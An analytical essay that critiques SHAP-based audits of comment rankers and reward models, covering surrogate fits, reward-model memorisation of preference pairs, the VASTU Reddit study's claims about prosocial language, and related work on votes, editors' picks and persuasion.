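A high R² still doesn't show that the opaque model uses the surrogate's features. Suppose a ranker computes score = 0.4 + 0.2·bullets, where "bullets" is 1 if a text contains bullet points and 0 otherwise. Author A uses them in 90% of texts and author B in 10%, and each wrote half of the texts. If an auditor records authorship but not bullet points, the surrogate predicts 0.58 for each of A's texts and 0.42 for each of B's. SHAP then attributes +0.08 to authorship for A's texts and −0.08 for B's, although the ranker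 doesn't use authorship.

This surrogate has an R² of 0.64, although the ranker has no information about authors. If B added bullet points to a text, the ranker's score would rise by 0.2 and the surrogate's prediction wouldn't change. The author's identity is metadata that serves as a proxy for style here. It would be an equally good proxy for accuracy if A's texts were more accurate and the ranker could detect that.

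### A surrogate audit of reward models

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* applies this design to reward models trained on two human preference datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked to chatbots and scored each reply from 1 to 100. The first replies in a conversation came from a pool of 21 language models, and later replies came from whichever model had scored highest in the first round. In COMMUNITY, about 770 English-speaking participants in India and the United States picked the best of four replies, all written by the same language model. The researchers turned these scores and choices into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred reply, about 58,000 from PRISM and 137,000 from COMMUNITY.

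They trained 25 reward models on each dataset and left a different selection of users out of each one. Every pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. As with DialogRPT, the difference between a model's two scores gives a probability that the preferred reply is the better one. The researchers averaged this probability in two ways:

- over the models that had the pair in their training data, which they call training memorisation, and
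- over the models that didn't, which they call testing generalisation.

A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability that models give the person's choice when they trained on the pair, minus the average when they didn't. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.6, the counterfactual memorisation is 0.3. A high value means that the models get the pair right mainly because it was in their training data.

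The surrogate is a small neural network that predicts one of these three numbers for each pair. Its inputs are the differences between the two replies in 84 text features, and metadata from the datasets. The text features cover length and complexity, emotion, politeness, sycophancy (flattering or going along with the user), dialogue acts such as questions or apologies, and behaviours such as complying with a request or adding a disclaimer. Another feature measures how far a reply treats the chatbot as human.

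The surrogate predicts how likely the reward models are to agree with the person's choice on a pair, so a positive SHAP value means a higher predicted chance of agreement, not a higher score for a reply. For held-out pairs, an auditor can still often work out which way a feature pushes the score. If the predicted chance of agreement rises when the reply the person preferred is longer, the reward models tend to favour longer replies.

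On pairs that the researchers kept back from fitting the surrogate, its R² was as follows:

| What the surrogate predicts | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when the pair was in training | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability when the pair was held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

These fits are good enough for the largest attributions to be informative, but the paper's claim that a small set of features largely explains the models' performance is too strong where the fit is weaker. In COMMUNITY, the surrogate leaves more than 60% of the variation on held-out pairs unexplained. Some of this is probably noise that no surrogate could predict, because each held-out probability is an average over only five models.

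### How much of the attribution went to metadata

Each feature block's rough share of the attribution is its mean absolute SHAP total divided by the sum of these totals across all blocks. The table shows these shares for the probability on training pairs and on held-out pairs. Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Block of features | PRISM, training | PRISM, held out | COMMUNITY, training | COMMUNITY, held out |
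|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language model wrote each reply | 33% | 26% | – | – |
| Strength of the person's preference | 24% | 7% | 57% | 25% |
| The person's background | 4% | 5% | 19% | 32% |
| Conversation type, ratings and content flags | 3% | 4% | – | – |
| Length and complexity | 10% | 21% | 7% | 13% |
| Compliance and similar behaviours | 8% | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| Emotion and dialogue acts | 12% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
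| Politeness | 2% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Sycophancy and human-likeness | 2% | 3% | 1% | 2% |

Metadata (everything in the first four rows) accounted for 65% of the attribution on training pairs and 42% on held-out pairs in PRISM, and 76% and 57% in COMMUNITY. But these totals include the strength of the person's preference, which describes the label rather than the circumstances of a reply. Without it, metadata's share falls to 41% and 36% in PRISM, and 19% and 32% in COMMUNITY. None of these features records when a reply appeared or its position on the screen, so the audit can't show how much timing and position matter.

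These attribution shares measure how far a block of features moves the surrogate's predictions, not how much variation it explains on its own. The identity of the language model had the largest attribution for counterfactual memorisation in PRISM, but its R² as the only predictor was 0.02. Length and complexity accounted for 21% of the attribution on held-out PRISM pairs but had an R² of 0.00 on their own. Perhaps these blocks matter mainly in combination with others, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

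The researchers also don't make it quite clear how they filled in absent features. They describe their SHAP values as conditional, but they reserved 1,000 pairs as background data, which the standard software uses for interventional filling. The metadata columns overlap a good deal, so the choice between the two methods could change the shares.

### Favourite language models

In PRISM, the reward models strongly favoured the replies of particular language models. When a person preferred a reply from a less favoured model to one from a more favoured model, the reward models were much less likely to score the preferred reply higher. This effect was moderate for pairs in their training data and large for other pairs, especially for the least favoured models. The reward models apparently learned which language models usually win and had to memorise the exceptions.

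The reward models never received the names of the language models and could only infer them from the text, for example from a characteristic tone or layout. The paper therefore counts a language model's identity among the shortcuts that a reward model can learn from a dataset without learning what people value.

That reading may be too harsh, because some language models write better replies than others, and a reward model that scores their replies highly may be responding to quality. The reward models ranked the 21 language models in an order close to the one implied by users' scores, with a Kendall's tau between 0.81 and 0.85, which means the two orders agreed on at least nine in ten pairs. The surrogate can't separate these explanations, because its identity columns also capture anything typical of a language model's replies that the 84 text features don't measure.

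Some evidence suggests that the reward models rely on differences between language models. When the same model wrote both replies, the reward models were substantially less likely to agree with the person, particularly on training pairs. But two replies from one model may be closer in quality, which would make the choice harder for any judge. A better test would be to rewrite a reply in another model's style while keeping its content, and then score it again.

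The person's background had a similar role in COMMUNITY. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these people's English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment designed to include more people with less education. The attribution to education may therefore reflect how they were recruited, so it is not evidence that less educated people's preferences are harder to predict.

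The paper's most surprising claim is that reward models memorise the pairs on which people's preferences are strong. One might want them to learn general rules for these obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. In PRISM, the probability on training pairs rose steadily with the strength of the preference, while the probability on held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes.

The link between weak preferences and low probabilities may come partly from the method. For PRISM, the researchers included preference strength in the training objective, so it naturally affected how well the models learned each pair. COMMUNITY has no scores for preference strength, so they estimated it from cases in which several people rated the same replies. If those people disagree, a reward model that gives each reply a single score can't match all their choices, even after training on every one.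 This alone would produce the link. The pattern appears in the surrogate's predictions, but it isn't clear that it reflects a general fault in how reward models learn.

The researchers also trained the models for three rounds, although performance on new pairs was best after one. The extra rounds help reveal memorisation but probably exaggerate it. However, when the researchers repeated the PRISM analysis with a reward model three times as large, the order of the blocks was almost the same.

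### Length, compliance and politeness

Among the text features, length and complexity mattered most on held-out PRISM pairs. The reward models were more likely to agree with the person's choice when the preferred reply was longer or more complex. Training on a pair weakened this tendency. The paper describes this as overgeneralisation, in which the models favour longer or more complex replies on new pairs and memorise the training pairs that don't fit that pattern.

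A separate analysis without SHAP had similar results. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that identifies a small number of recurring differences between texts, and had another language model describe each difference. In PRISM, the pairs that the models got right only after training on them tended to have very short preferred replies, sometimes a single word. The pairs that the models got right both before and after training tended to have long, neutral preferred replies that did what the user asked.

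Compliance had a similar effect to length. The models' rankings were more likely to match the person's choice when only the preferred reply complied with the request, and the models did substantially worse when the person had preferred a refusal. In PRISM, the models also had difficulty with held-out pairs in which the preferred reply contained disclaimers or comments about being an AI.

Politeness accounted for only 2 to 5% of the attribution, and its direction gives little reason to think these reward models penalise it. In COMMUNITY, the models were more likely to match the person's choice when the preferred reply was more polite, and in PRISM they were less likely to match it on held-out pairs when the preferred reply was impolite. However, when only the preferred reply accepted the user's framing of a question without challenge, the models were less likely to match the person's choice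 on held-out pairs from both datasets. The reward models therefore seem to give less weight to this kind of acceptance than the people who chose those replies did.

The researchers describe all these results as associations, not causal estimates of how the reward models work. A reply that accepts the user's framing may also be shorter or less informative, and the surrogate may not separate these traits correctly. Testing whether the agreement itself lowers the reward would require editing the replies and running the reward models again.

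## Where has prosocial language counted against a comment?

The main published case is *VASTU*, in which Goyal and colleagues used SHAP to explain classifiers of Reddit comments. Scores for agreement, politeness and support had a positive average SHAP value in advice communities and negative averages in communities about gaming, science and politics. These averages don't establish the researchers' conclusion that some communities penalise prosocial language, because the same signs could appear if a model rewarded such language everywhere.

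### The VASTU results

The dataset contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits in five topics, posted in 2016 and 2017. (The paper describes the class of low-rated comments in two ways, so it isn't certain that the 70th percentile was the cut-off throughout.)

Goyal and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier and chose boosted trees for the SHAP analysis. For each topic, they averaged the signed SHAP values of each of their 11 feature groups over the test comments and communities. They interpret a positive average as a push towards "high" and a negative one towards "low". The table shows the averages they discuss in the text, with dashes for the others.

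| Feature group | Advice | Q&A | Science | Politics | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosociality (agreement, politeness, support) | +0.121 | – | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.056 |
| Self-focus ("I", "me", "my") | +0.098 | −0.066 | −0.070 | – | – |
| Questions | −0.067 | +0.049 | +0.036 | −0.035 | – |
| Readability | – | – | +0.057 | +0.059 | – |
| Cognitive language | +0.013 | – | −0.023 | −0.037 | – |

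They suggest explanations for most of these patterns. Self-focus does well in advice communities because personal experience is central there, and badly in science and Q&A because those communities prefer objective, general information. Questions suit communities devoted to inquiry better than advice communities, where people want definite guidance. Clear writing helps with complex topics. Cognitive language (words about reasoning, causes and certainty) may sound like hedging in a debate and like thoughtfulness in a supportive forum.

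The paper describes the prosociality result more strongly in the discussion than in the results. The results section calls the values for gaming, science and politics "negative or negligible", while the discussion says prosociality can be "penalized in certain competitive or debate-oriented spaces". The paper also describes cognitive language as penalised in science, where its value is −0.023, closer to zero than any of the three negative values for prosociality. So it isn't clear how small a value has to be to count as negligible.

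### How large are the values?

The description of the SHAP analysis doesn't specify whether these averages are in log-odds or probabilities. The standard software uses log-odds for a boosted classifier unless the user selects probabilities. If the averages are in log-odds, the effects are small. For a comment with a 50% chance of being "high", the gaming value of −0.056 lowers the probability to 48.6%, a value of −0.029 lowers it to 49.3%, and the advice value of +0.121 raises it to 53%. If the averages are in probabilities, the effects are about four times as large, and the gaming value is a fall of 5.6 percentage points.

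The figures also don't support the claim that prosocial language is the strongest predictor of approval in advice communities, because positive and negative values cancel in these averages. Prosocial language has a large signed average there, but another feature could have a stronger effect and still average near zero if it raised some comments' scores a lot and lowered others just as much.

The boosted trees were only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.69 in politics, 0.68 in Q&A, 0.67 in advice, 0.66 in gaming and 0.64 in science. In the science communities, the model scored a low-rated comment above a high-rated one in more than a third of pairs. SHAP can explain a weak model's scores correctly, but the explanation is weaker evidence about what voters like.

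### Could the signs reflect how people write in each topic?

Mean signed SHAP depends on both the model's rule and how the audited comments differ from the background data. To interpret the gaming value, we would need to know which comments served as background and whether the analysis used one pooled model or a separate model for each community. The description of the SHAP analysis specifies neither. Three arrangements seem plausible, and −0.056 would not be sufficient evidence of a penalty under any of them.

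| Model explained | Background data | What a negative average in gaming could mean |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | Comments from all communities | The model rewards prosocial language, and gaming comments contain less of it than average |
| One model per community | Comments from all communities | The same, except that each community's model has its own rule |
| One model per community | Comments from the same community | Sampling noise or an approximation in the software, since the exact average would be zero |

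The negative average in the first two rows could also come from a real penalty, if gaming comments were more prosocial than the background. The sign alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

A hypothetical pooled model can reproduce all four reported values while rewarding prosocial language equally in every topic. Suppose the model adds each comment's prosociality score, which ranges from 0 to 1, to its log-odds, and the average score across all communities is 0.400. With interventional filling, a topic's mean signed SHAP value equals its average prosociality score minus 0.400.

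| Topic | Invented average prosociality | Resulting mean signed SHAP | Value in VASTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.521 | +0.121 | +0.121 |
| Gaming | 0.344 | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Science | 0.352 | −0.048 | −0.048 |
| Politics | 0.371 | −0.029 | −0.029 |

Making a gaming comment more supportive would raise its score in this model. The assumed differences between topics are also plausible, since supportive wording is presumably more common in replies to people with personal problems than in replies about games or physics.

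Self-focus fits the same pattern. People probably talk about their own experience more when giving advice than when explaining a scientific result, so a model that rewarded "I" equally in every topic could produce the positive average for advice and the negative one for science. The explanation that personal experience is central to advice communities doesn't help decide the matter, because it could account for how often people write "I" as easily as for how they vote.

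The assumed rule would have to penalise questions. The dataset consists of comments, and most comments in a Q&A forum are presumably answers, which may contain few questions. If so, a model that penalised questions everywhere would give Q&A a positive average. It would give advice a negative one if commenters there often ask the person seeking advice for more details.

The paper contains a few clues about which model the researchers applied SHAP to. They write that they chose boosted trees because these performed best among the feature-based models. That is true of the pooled models, where boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.66 and logistic regression 0.65. But among models each trained on a single community, logistic regression did better, averaging 0.69 against 0.67 for boosted trees. The stated reason therefore makes more sense if the researchers applied SHAP to the pooled model.

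The prosociality values are also close to what we would expect from a pooled model. If the background represents all the communities fairly and each topic has the same number of comments, a feature group's five topic averages must add up to about zero. The four known prosociality values add up to −0.012, so Q&A would need a value of about +0.012. The researchers don't include Q&A among the topics with negative or negligible effects, which is at least compatible with a small positive value.

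The readability result fits a pooled model less well. Its values in politics and science add up to +0.116, so the other three topics would have to total −0.116. A negative total that large is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the effect as broadly positive. They also present the SHAP results as support for community-specific models, which would be a little odd if they had explained only the pooled one. The evidence is too mixed to settle which model they used.

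If they did explain each community's model with background data from that community, the averages should be close to zero. Suppose the SHAP values for prosociality have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each community, and the background is a random sample of 100 comments. Chance differences between that sample and the whole community would give the average a standard error of about 0.03. Averaging over three communities would reduce this to about 0.017. The politics value of −0.029 wouldn't be clearly different from zero, but the advice value of +0.121 would be too large to be due to chance. With a larger background, even the politics value would need another explanation, such as the approximation in the original version of TreeSHAP.

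Goyal and colleagues note that boosted trees give stable importance estimates, but a stable average can still suggest the wrong direction for a feature's effect, as it did in the debate forum example.

Much of this would be easy to check, because the researchers plan to release the comments' ID numbers and computed features, though not the text. Anyone could then compare average prosociality across topics. A better check would be a dependence plot of politeness for each community, or at least the correlation between politeness scores and their SHAP values. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* reports this correlation for its own features. A negative correlation in a gaming community's own model would be much better evidence of a penalty than a negative average.

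### Do communities reward different language at all?

Other results in *VASTU* give some support to the broader claim that communities differ in what they reward. Logistic regression has one coefficient for each feature, so a pooled version gives politeness the same weight in every community. Training a separate model for each community raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.65 to 0.69, but that of boosted trees only from 0.66 to 0.67. This is roughly what we would expect if the effect of wording varied between communities, because a pooled tree model can already vary the effect of politeness with other features that partly indicate the topic.

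The difference has other possible causes, though. A model for one community is trained on about a fifteenth of the pooled data, and this may hurt boosted trees more than logistic regression. The AUROC of the community-specific models also varied between communities, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for both methods. And even if communities do reward different language, the improvement could come from any of the features, so it doesn't show that politeness, agreement or support has opposite effects in different communities.

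The community-specific logistic regressions would have been a natural place to look for a penalty. They were more accurate than the boosted trees on average, and at least as accurate in every topic in the researchers' breakdown. The sign of each model's politeness coefficient shows whether its score rises or falls when politeness increases and the other inputs stay the same. The 15 coefficients, with an uncertainty estimate for each, would show which of these models penalise politeness, without requiring background data.

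Goyal and colleagues also ran a simple test that doesn't depend on SHAP. They ranked comments by 1 minus their toxicity score, which puts the least toxic first. The average AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so highly rated comments were if anything a little more toxic than low-rated ones. The standard deviation between communities was 0.05, however, so the ranking may have done better than guessing in some of them. Toxicity also isn't the opposite of prosociality, since a dry factual answer can score low on both.

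There is reasonable evidence that general standards of good behaviour don't predict votes well on Reddit, and weaker evidence that the effects of wording differ between communities. Neither result shows that a supportive comment loses approval because it is supportive.

### What the prosociality group measures

The three scores in the prosociality group overlap a great deal. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), a study of upvoted Reddit comments that shares authors with *VASTU*, used BERT models from Bao and colleagues to score comments for support, agreement and politeness. For comments from 2016, it reports variance inflation factors of 4.44 for support, 2.82 for agreement and 2.12 for politeness. The factor equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a score's variation that the other two can predict, which is 77% for support, 65% for agreement and 53% for politeness. The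 overlap was slightly greater in comments from 2022.

Reporting a total for the group is sensible when the traits overlap this much, but the total can't show which trait matters. For example, the gaming value of −0.056 might be the sum of −0.086 for agreement and +0.030 for politeness and support together, in which case the negative value would come from agreement rather than courtesy.

The overlap also complicates the logistic regressions suggested above. A coefficient for politeness describes what happens when politeness rises while agreement and support stay the same, but the three scores tend to move together. An auditor would need to look at the coefficients jointly or combine the three scores into one. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* does the latter and relates a single prosociality score to votes.

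The SHAP groups also leave out most of the model's inputs. Goyal and colleagues describe them as covering more than 80 features, but their complete list contains only 28, including three for prosociality, five for cognitive language and four for references to time. The list omits more than 50 features, and the model's sentence embeddings don't belong to any group, so the reported group values don't add up to the difference between a topic's mean score and the background mean, as a full set of SHAP values would.

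The model may reward warmth through its embeddings, as in the earlier example with the "warm" input, so a supportive rewrite could raise the total score despite the prosociality group's negative value. The embeddings could instead carry a much larger penalty than the one in the table. Comment length is also missing from the groups, and would be useful to see because comments expressing thanks or agreement are often short.

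Tone is spread across more than one of the reported feature groups. The affective group combines an overall sentiment score with counts of positive and negative emotion words, and another group covers social words along with "we" and "you". Writing a comment more warmly would probably change several of these features at once, so to estimate the effect, an auditor would have to change the text, recompute every feature and run the model again.

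Retraining the model without the three prosociality scores would also help. If its accuracy in the gaming communities stayed the same, those scores would add little to what the other features capture, and there would be less reason to base a theory on their sign. A fall in accuracy would show that the scores add information, but not whether higher scores raise or lower the model's prediction.

### Explanations that fit too easily

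Goyal and colleagues base their claim about genuine community norms on how interpretable the patterns are, but one could find an interpretation for almost any pattern in the table of SHAP values. If questions had a positive value in advice communities, the explanation could be that a good adviser asks about the situation before recommending anything. If self-focus had a positive value in Q&A, it could be that readers trust people with direct experience.

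Elsewhere, the paper suggests that approval is most predictable in political communities because valued comments there consistently show features such as civility and well-reasoned arguments. Yet both prosociality and cognitive language have negative SHAP values in politics. Both claims can be true, since a comment can be civil without being supportive, and can argue well without using many words from the cognitive categories. But then the feature scores are poor measures of civility and reasoning, and a negative value isn't good evidence that the community dislikes either one.

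The explanation for cognitive language has a similar weakness. The group includes words expressing certainty as well as doubt. If a negative value came mainly from words such as "always" and "definitely", the community would be penalising overconfidence, which is nearly the opposite of hedging. The group total doesn't show which kind of word produced the value.

An explanation based on debate doesn't fit the order of the prosociality values very well either. Politics is the topic most obviously given to debate, but its value is closer to zero than the values for science and gaming. People go to the gaming communities to discuss games, not to compete as the description "competitive" might suggest. Goyal and colleagues write that valued comments in one of these communities, the online game forum r/2007scape, thrive on humour and the community's own jargon. If jokes get the most votes there,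 supportive comments may do worse because they are less funny, not because voters object to support.

The limitations section is more careful. It also includes the caveats that SHAP finds correlations rather than established causes of approval, and that Reddit's norms may have changed since 2017. This leaves the much narrower claim that, in this dataset, the model's attributions to certain measurable kinds of wording differ by topic. That claim is well supported, but the claim about norms needs evidence beyond the SHAP values.

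### Other SHAP audits

Only one published SHAP audit seems to report a negative value for a measured prosocial trait in a model of approval. Several others come close, but they either predict something other than approval or don't find a negative value. This isn't strong evidence that such penalties are rare, because few audits include prosocial features.

The closest study in subject is of an Alzheimer's forum, where Ni and colleagues found that comments with little joy in their wording got fewer replies. If joy is a rough sign of warmth, this is the opposite of the penalty in *VASTU*. It is more consistent with the positive value for advice communities, which also involve people seeking help. The comparison is loose, though, because Ni and colleagues measured replies rather than votes.

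Among audits of reward models, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* comes closest to finding a penalty for prosocial language. It reports lower scores for replies that accept the user's framing without challenge. But accepting a framing isn't necessarily prosocial, since it may leave the user with a harmful misunderstanding, and politeness itself tended to raise a reply's score.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which pairs a chatbot response people chose with one they rejected. They gave the models four features in addition to the text: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request, and how similar it was to the prompt. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with less than 0.74 for models that used only the text.

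Oprea and Bâra conclude from SHAP and LIME that the models' decisions depend on safety and supportive framing in context, not on isolated keywords. But none of their four features measures support or politeness, so the audit can't show whether either trait raises or lowers the score. They worry that reward models may favour polite phrasing even when it doesn't improve the content, which is the reverse of the concern in *VASTU*.

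They also found that individual features had weak effects alone but influenced the models through interactions. Their design allows this because the score includes terms that multiply the measured features by the model's representation of the text, so the effect of toxicity can depend on what the response is about. If politeness works similarly in comment rankers, a single average for each topic would miss most of its effect.

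*Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (2020) uses SHAP to study persuasion by finding which features of written reviews best predict how people respond to them in a game. The researchers also trained a BERT model to predict features that SHAP had ranked highly, and compared it with a model trained to predict randomly chosen features. They took the results as additional evidence that the highly ranked features mattered for persuasion.

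Even after this test, the researchers warn that some of the features may only correlate with unknown ones that actually persuade people. The warning applies at least as much to the gaming result, because supportive comments there may differ from popular ones in humour, length or timing.

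## Do debate and competition themselves penalise prosocial behaviour?

*VASTU* suggests that competitive and debate-oriented communities penalise prosocial language. Its average SHAP values can't establish this, and studies that compare wording directly with votes, persuasion, trust or victory have mixed results. On Reddit, words of agreement and positive emotion go with slightly higher scores. In a newspaper's forum, positive comments get slightly fewer upvotes, but also fewer downvotes. The clearest case against friendliness comes from a strategy game in which players form alliances and betray each other.

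### Votes on Reddit posts

In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues began with 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, made between May and September 2020. They estimated how a post's wording affects its chance of a high score, meaning a score in the top quarter for its subreddit that month:

1. For each high-scoring post, they drew about three posts from the bottom half of scores in the same subreddit on the same day. This gave them about 813,000 posts.
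2. They recorded each author's history in the first two weeks of May, including average scores and how often moderators removed the author's posts.
3. In each subreddit, a model that used this history but no wording estimated each post's chance of a high score. They divided the posts into ten bands by this chance, so that authors in the same band had similar prospects.
4. Within these bands, a logistic regression estimated the effect of each feature of the wording, holding the other features, the author's history, the day and the hour fixed.

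Each result is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a high score change when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a post with a 25% chance of a high score, roughly the share of high-scoring posts in the sample.

| Feature | Odds ratio | A 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.97 | 24.4% |
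| Assent ("agree", "OK") | 1.02 | 25.4% |
| Positive emotion ("happy", "love") | 1.04 | 25.7% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19.1% |
| Readability | 1.40 | 31.8% |

These figures are mostly evidence against a general penalty on prosocial language. Toxic posts do worse, and posts with more words of agreement or positive emotion do better. Posts with more tentative words also do worse, which may be an exception, because people often use "maybe" or "perhaps" to soften a criticism. But these words can also express real doubt, so the lower odds may not be a reaction to politeness. All four effects are very small compared with those of questions and readability.

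Goyal and colleagues also measured politeness with ConvoKit, a toolkit for analysing conversations, but found no statistically significant effect. Of their surface features, only readability and the share of questions had significant effects. The result for politeness could mean that it made no difference anywhere, or that it helped in some subreddits and hurt in others, leaving an average effect close to zero.

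A separate test predicted high scores from a single number that combined measures of support, agreement and politeness. Its AUROC was 0.573, compared with 0.654 for boosted trees with the full set of features. Prosociality therefore helps a little in predicting votes, but this figure doesn't show whether it goes with higher or lower scores.

All the odds ratios depend on the assumption that no unrecorded factor influences both wording and votes. A photo could easily be such a factor, since the study has no features for images and a picture of a puppy may attract both warm words and upvotes. Goyal and colleagues therefore simulated hidden factors of different strengths for four features. The effect of toxicity disappeared once a hidden factor explained 2% of the remaining variation in both toxicity and votes. A hidden factor could plausibly be that strong, because an author's earlier removal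 rate explains 3% and their earlier scores explain 12%. The effect of readability would disappear only at 15%. Assent, tentative words and positive emotion weren't among the four features, but their effects are no larger than that of toxicity and may disappear just as easily.

### How an average over 100 communities can hide a reversal

The regression allows for some communities voting more generously than others, but it estimates one effect for each feature across all 100 communities. Suppose assent had an odds ratio of 1.05 in 80 communities and 0.91 in the other 20, and every community had equal weight. The pooled odds ratio would be about 1.02, the same as in the table, even though a fifth of the communities penalised assent.

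Goyal and colleagues estimated separate effects for new and established accounts. Readability, for example, had an odds ratio of 1.65 for new accounts and 1.40 for established ones. The same technique could be used to estimate the effect of politeness separately in gaming, political and advice communities. This would test *VASTU*'s claim much more directly than average SHAP values do.

There is some evidence that gaming and debate communities have their own voting patterns. When the researchers trained a separate model for each subreddit, the ten subreddits that gained most over the pooled model saw AUROC rise by 0.10 to 0.23. They included the video game communities r/gtaonline, r/wow, r/Minecraft and r/Terraria, and r/unpopularopinion, where people post views they expect others to reject. As with *VASTU*'s community-specific models, these gains don't show that any of the communities penalises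 politeness.

The results for posts may not apply to comments either. A post starts a thread, so its author usually has nobody to thank or agree with, and "OK" may just introduce a story. Most polite and supportive language on a forum presumably appears in replies. Toxicity lowered the odds for posts, but when *VASTU* ranked comments from least to most toxic, the ranking did slightly worse than guessing. The two datasets come from different years and only the study of posts adjusts for the author's history, so the difference may have other causes.

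### Votes and editors' picks in a news forum

A newspaper's comment section is closer to a debate than most of Reddit is. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) examines 1.2 million comments on 5,874 articles in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. Comments there can receive approval from readers, who vote them up or down, and from staff and volunteers, who pin only 0.5% of them to the top of the discussion as "Editors' Picks".

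A language model scored how positive and how negative each comment was. Böwing and Gildersleve then used regressions to relate these scores to votes and picks, adjusting for the comment's length, readability and timing, the author's follower count and the newspaper section. The table converts their coefficients into percentage changes for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Upvotes | Downvotes | Odds of an editors' pick |
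|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | −2.1% | −6.3% | +14.7% |
| Negative sentiment | −1.0% | +3.4% | −3.5% |

Whether these readers penalise positive comments depends on how one counts their votes. Positive comments get fewer upvotes, but they also get fewer downvotes, and their ratio of upvotes to downvotes is about 4.5% higher. The average comment has 5.4 upvotes and 1.4 downvotes. If it were more positive, it would lose about 0.11 upvotes and 0.09 downvotes, so the difference between the two, which is roughly how Reddit calculates a score, would hardly change.

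A ranker trained on upvotes could therefore learn a small penalty for positive comments, while one trained on the same readers' vote ratio could learn a small reward. Readers may react less to positive comments, since the drop in downvotes suggests they don't object to them.

Editors prefer positive comments more strongly than readers do. Editors are also more likely to pick comments that address someone as "you", but downvotes on these comments rise much more than upvotes. This may be because "you" is common in arguments between readers.

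An earlier study of the *New York Times* by Juarez Miro fits *VASTU*'s pattern better. As Böwing and Gildersleve summarise it, readers favoured direct and confrontational comments, while editors chose more conciliatory and articulate ones. Only 17.2% of the comments appeared on both the readers' and the editors' lists. At *Der Standard*, the average overlap between the pinned comments and an equal number of the most upvoted ones was 59.5%. Pinning may cause some of this overlap, because readers are more likely to see a pinned comment and vote for it.

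Neither study measures politeness itself. Sentiment is a poor substitute because a courteous objection can sound more negative than a gleeful insult. A confrontational comment can also be polite.

Böwing and Gildersleve also tested what readers would see under different ranking rules. They scored each rule from −1 to 1, where 1 means the most positive comments come first, 0 is no better than a random order, and −1 means the most negative come first. Ranking comments by the upvotes a regression predicted lowered the score for the first ten comments by 0.124 compared with a random order, the largest effect on sentiment of any rule they tried. Putting the comments with the fewest downvotes first favoured more positive comments instead.

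A learned ranker can magnify a weak preference in this way. Its predictions depend only on a comment's measured features, while actual votes also depend on many unrelated things, so sorting by predictions separates comments by those features much more sharply than sorting by votes. The effect on sentiment was still modest, whereas the same ranking raised the corresponding score for vocabulary variety by 0.418.

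Across whole discussions, even ranking comments by predicted editors' picks moved negative comments up slightly, although editors prefer positive ones. This may be because editors also prefer longer and more complex comments, which may tend to be more negative. If so, a ranker could reward positive sentiment when everything else stays fixed and still show readers a more negative discussion.

### Winning an audience and changing a mind

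Votes on a comment don't show whether it persuaded anyone. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (Zhou, Farag and Vlachos, 2024) reviews several studies that measure what happened after a debate or dispute. In one of them, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tracked how ideas passed between the two sides and found that the winners engaged more effectively with their opponents' arguments. We can learn little about politeness from this finding, because a debater can engage with an argument by conceding a point or by harshly attacking it.

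De Kock and Vlachos (2021), also in the review, measure politeness more directly. They predicted which disputes between Wikipedia editors would escalate to mediation. Both the average use of politeness markers and the change in their use during a conversation helped predict escalation. But this alone doesn't show whether politeness calms or inflames a dispute. Editors may also become more formal because a discussion is going badly, in which case their politeness would be a result of the conflict.

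Persuading people to act may work differently again. Wang and colleagues (2019) studied conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. According to Zhou and colleagues, explaining how to donate was the only strategy with a significant positive effect. This suggests that practical information can matter more than the style of an appeal, but it isn't evidence that warmth is penalised.

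*Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, a more recent paper by Pireaud, David and colleagues, studies changes in the debaters' own opinions. It uses 600 debates in which each side was either a person or the language model GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and most didn't change their rating. The researchers divided each debate into short claims and reasons, recorded which ones supported or attacked others, and trained a model on these links to predict changes of opinion.

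One feature of a link, "Sign of Agreement", records whether a speaker openly accepts another point. It needs careful interpretation because speakers sometimes accept a point to prepare a rebuttal. In a debate about the death penalty, the speaker against it calls heinous crimes "undoubtedly deplorable" and then argues that killing the criminal makes the violence worse. The first remark counts as a sign of agreement, and a forum's agreement score might treat it as prosocial because it openly accepts the other side's point.

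Pireaud and colleagues report that their model predicts changes of opinion about as well as neural networks and language models, and better on most measures. Predictive accuracy can't show whether conceding a point helps to persuade an opponent. The features are also noisy because a language model assigned them, and when identifying links between claims, it matched human experts only 44% of the time. About 37% of the participants whose opinions the model predicts had to argue against their own initial view or had no clear view to defend. Some of them may have changed their minds because of their own arguments rather than their opponents'.

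Persuading an opponent is also a different task from pleasing spectators. A reply that concedes half of someone's point may change that person's mind but win few votes from readers who wanted a decisive rebuttal. ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it, would be a good place to test this because it records both votes and persuasion for the same comments. Pireaud and colleagues cite research on the subreddit that links storytelling to persuasion, but a test would need to compare how concession affects votes and persuasion.

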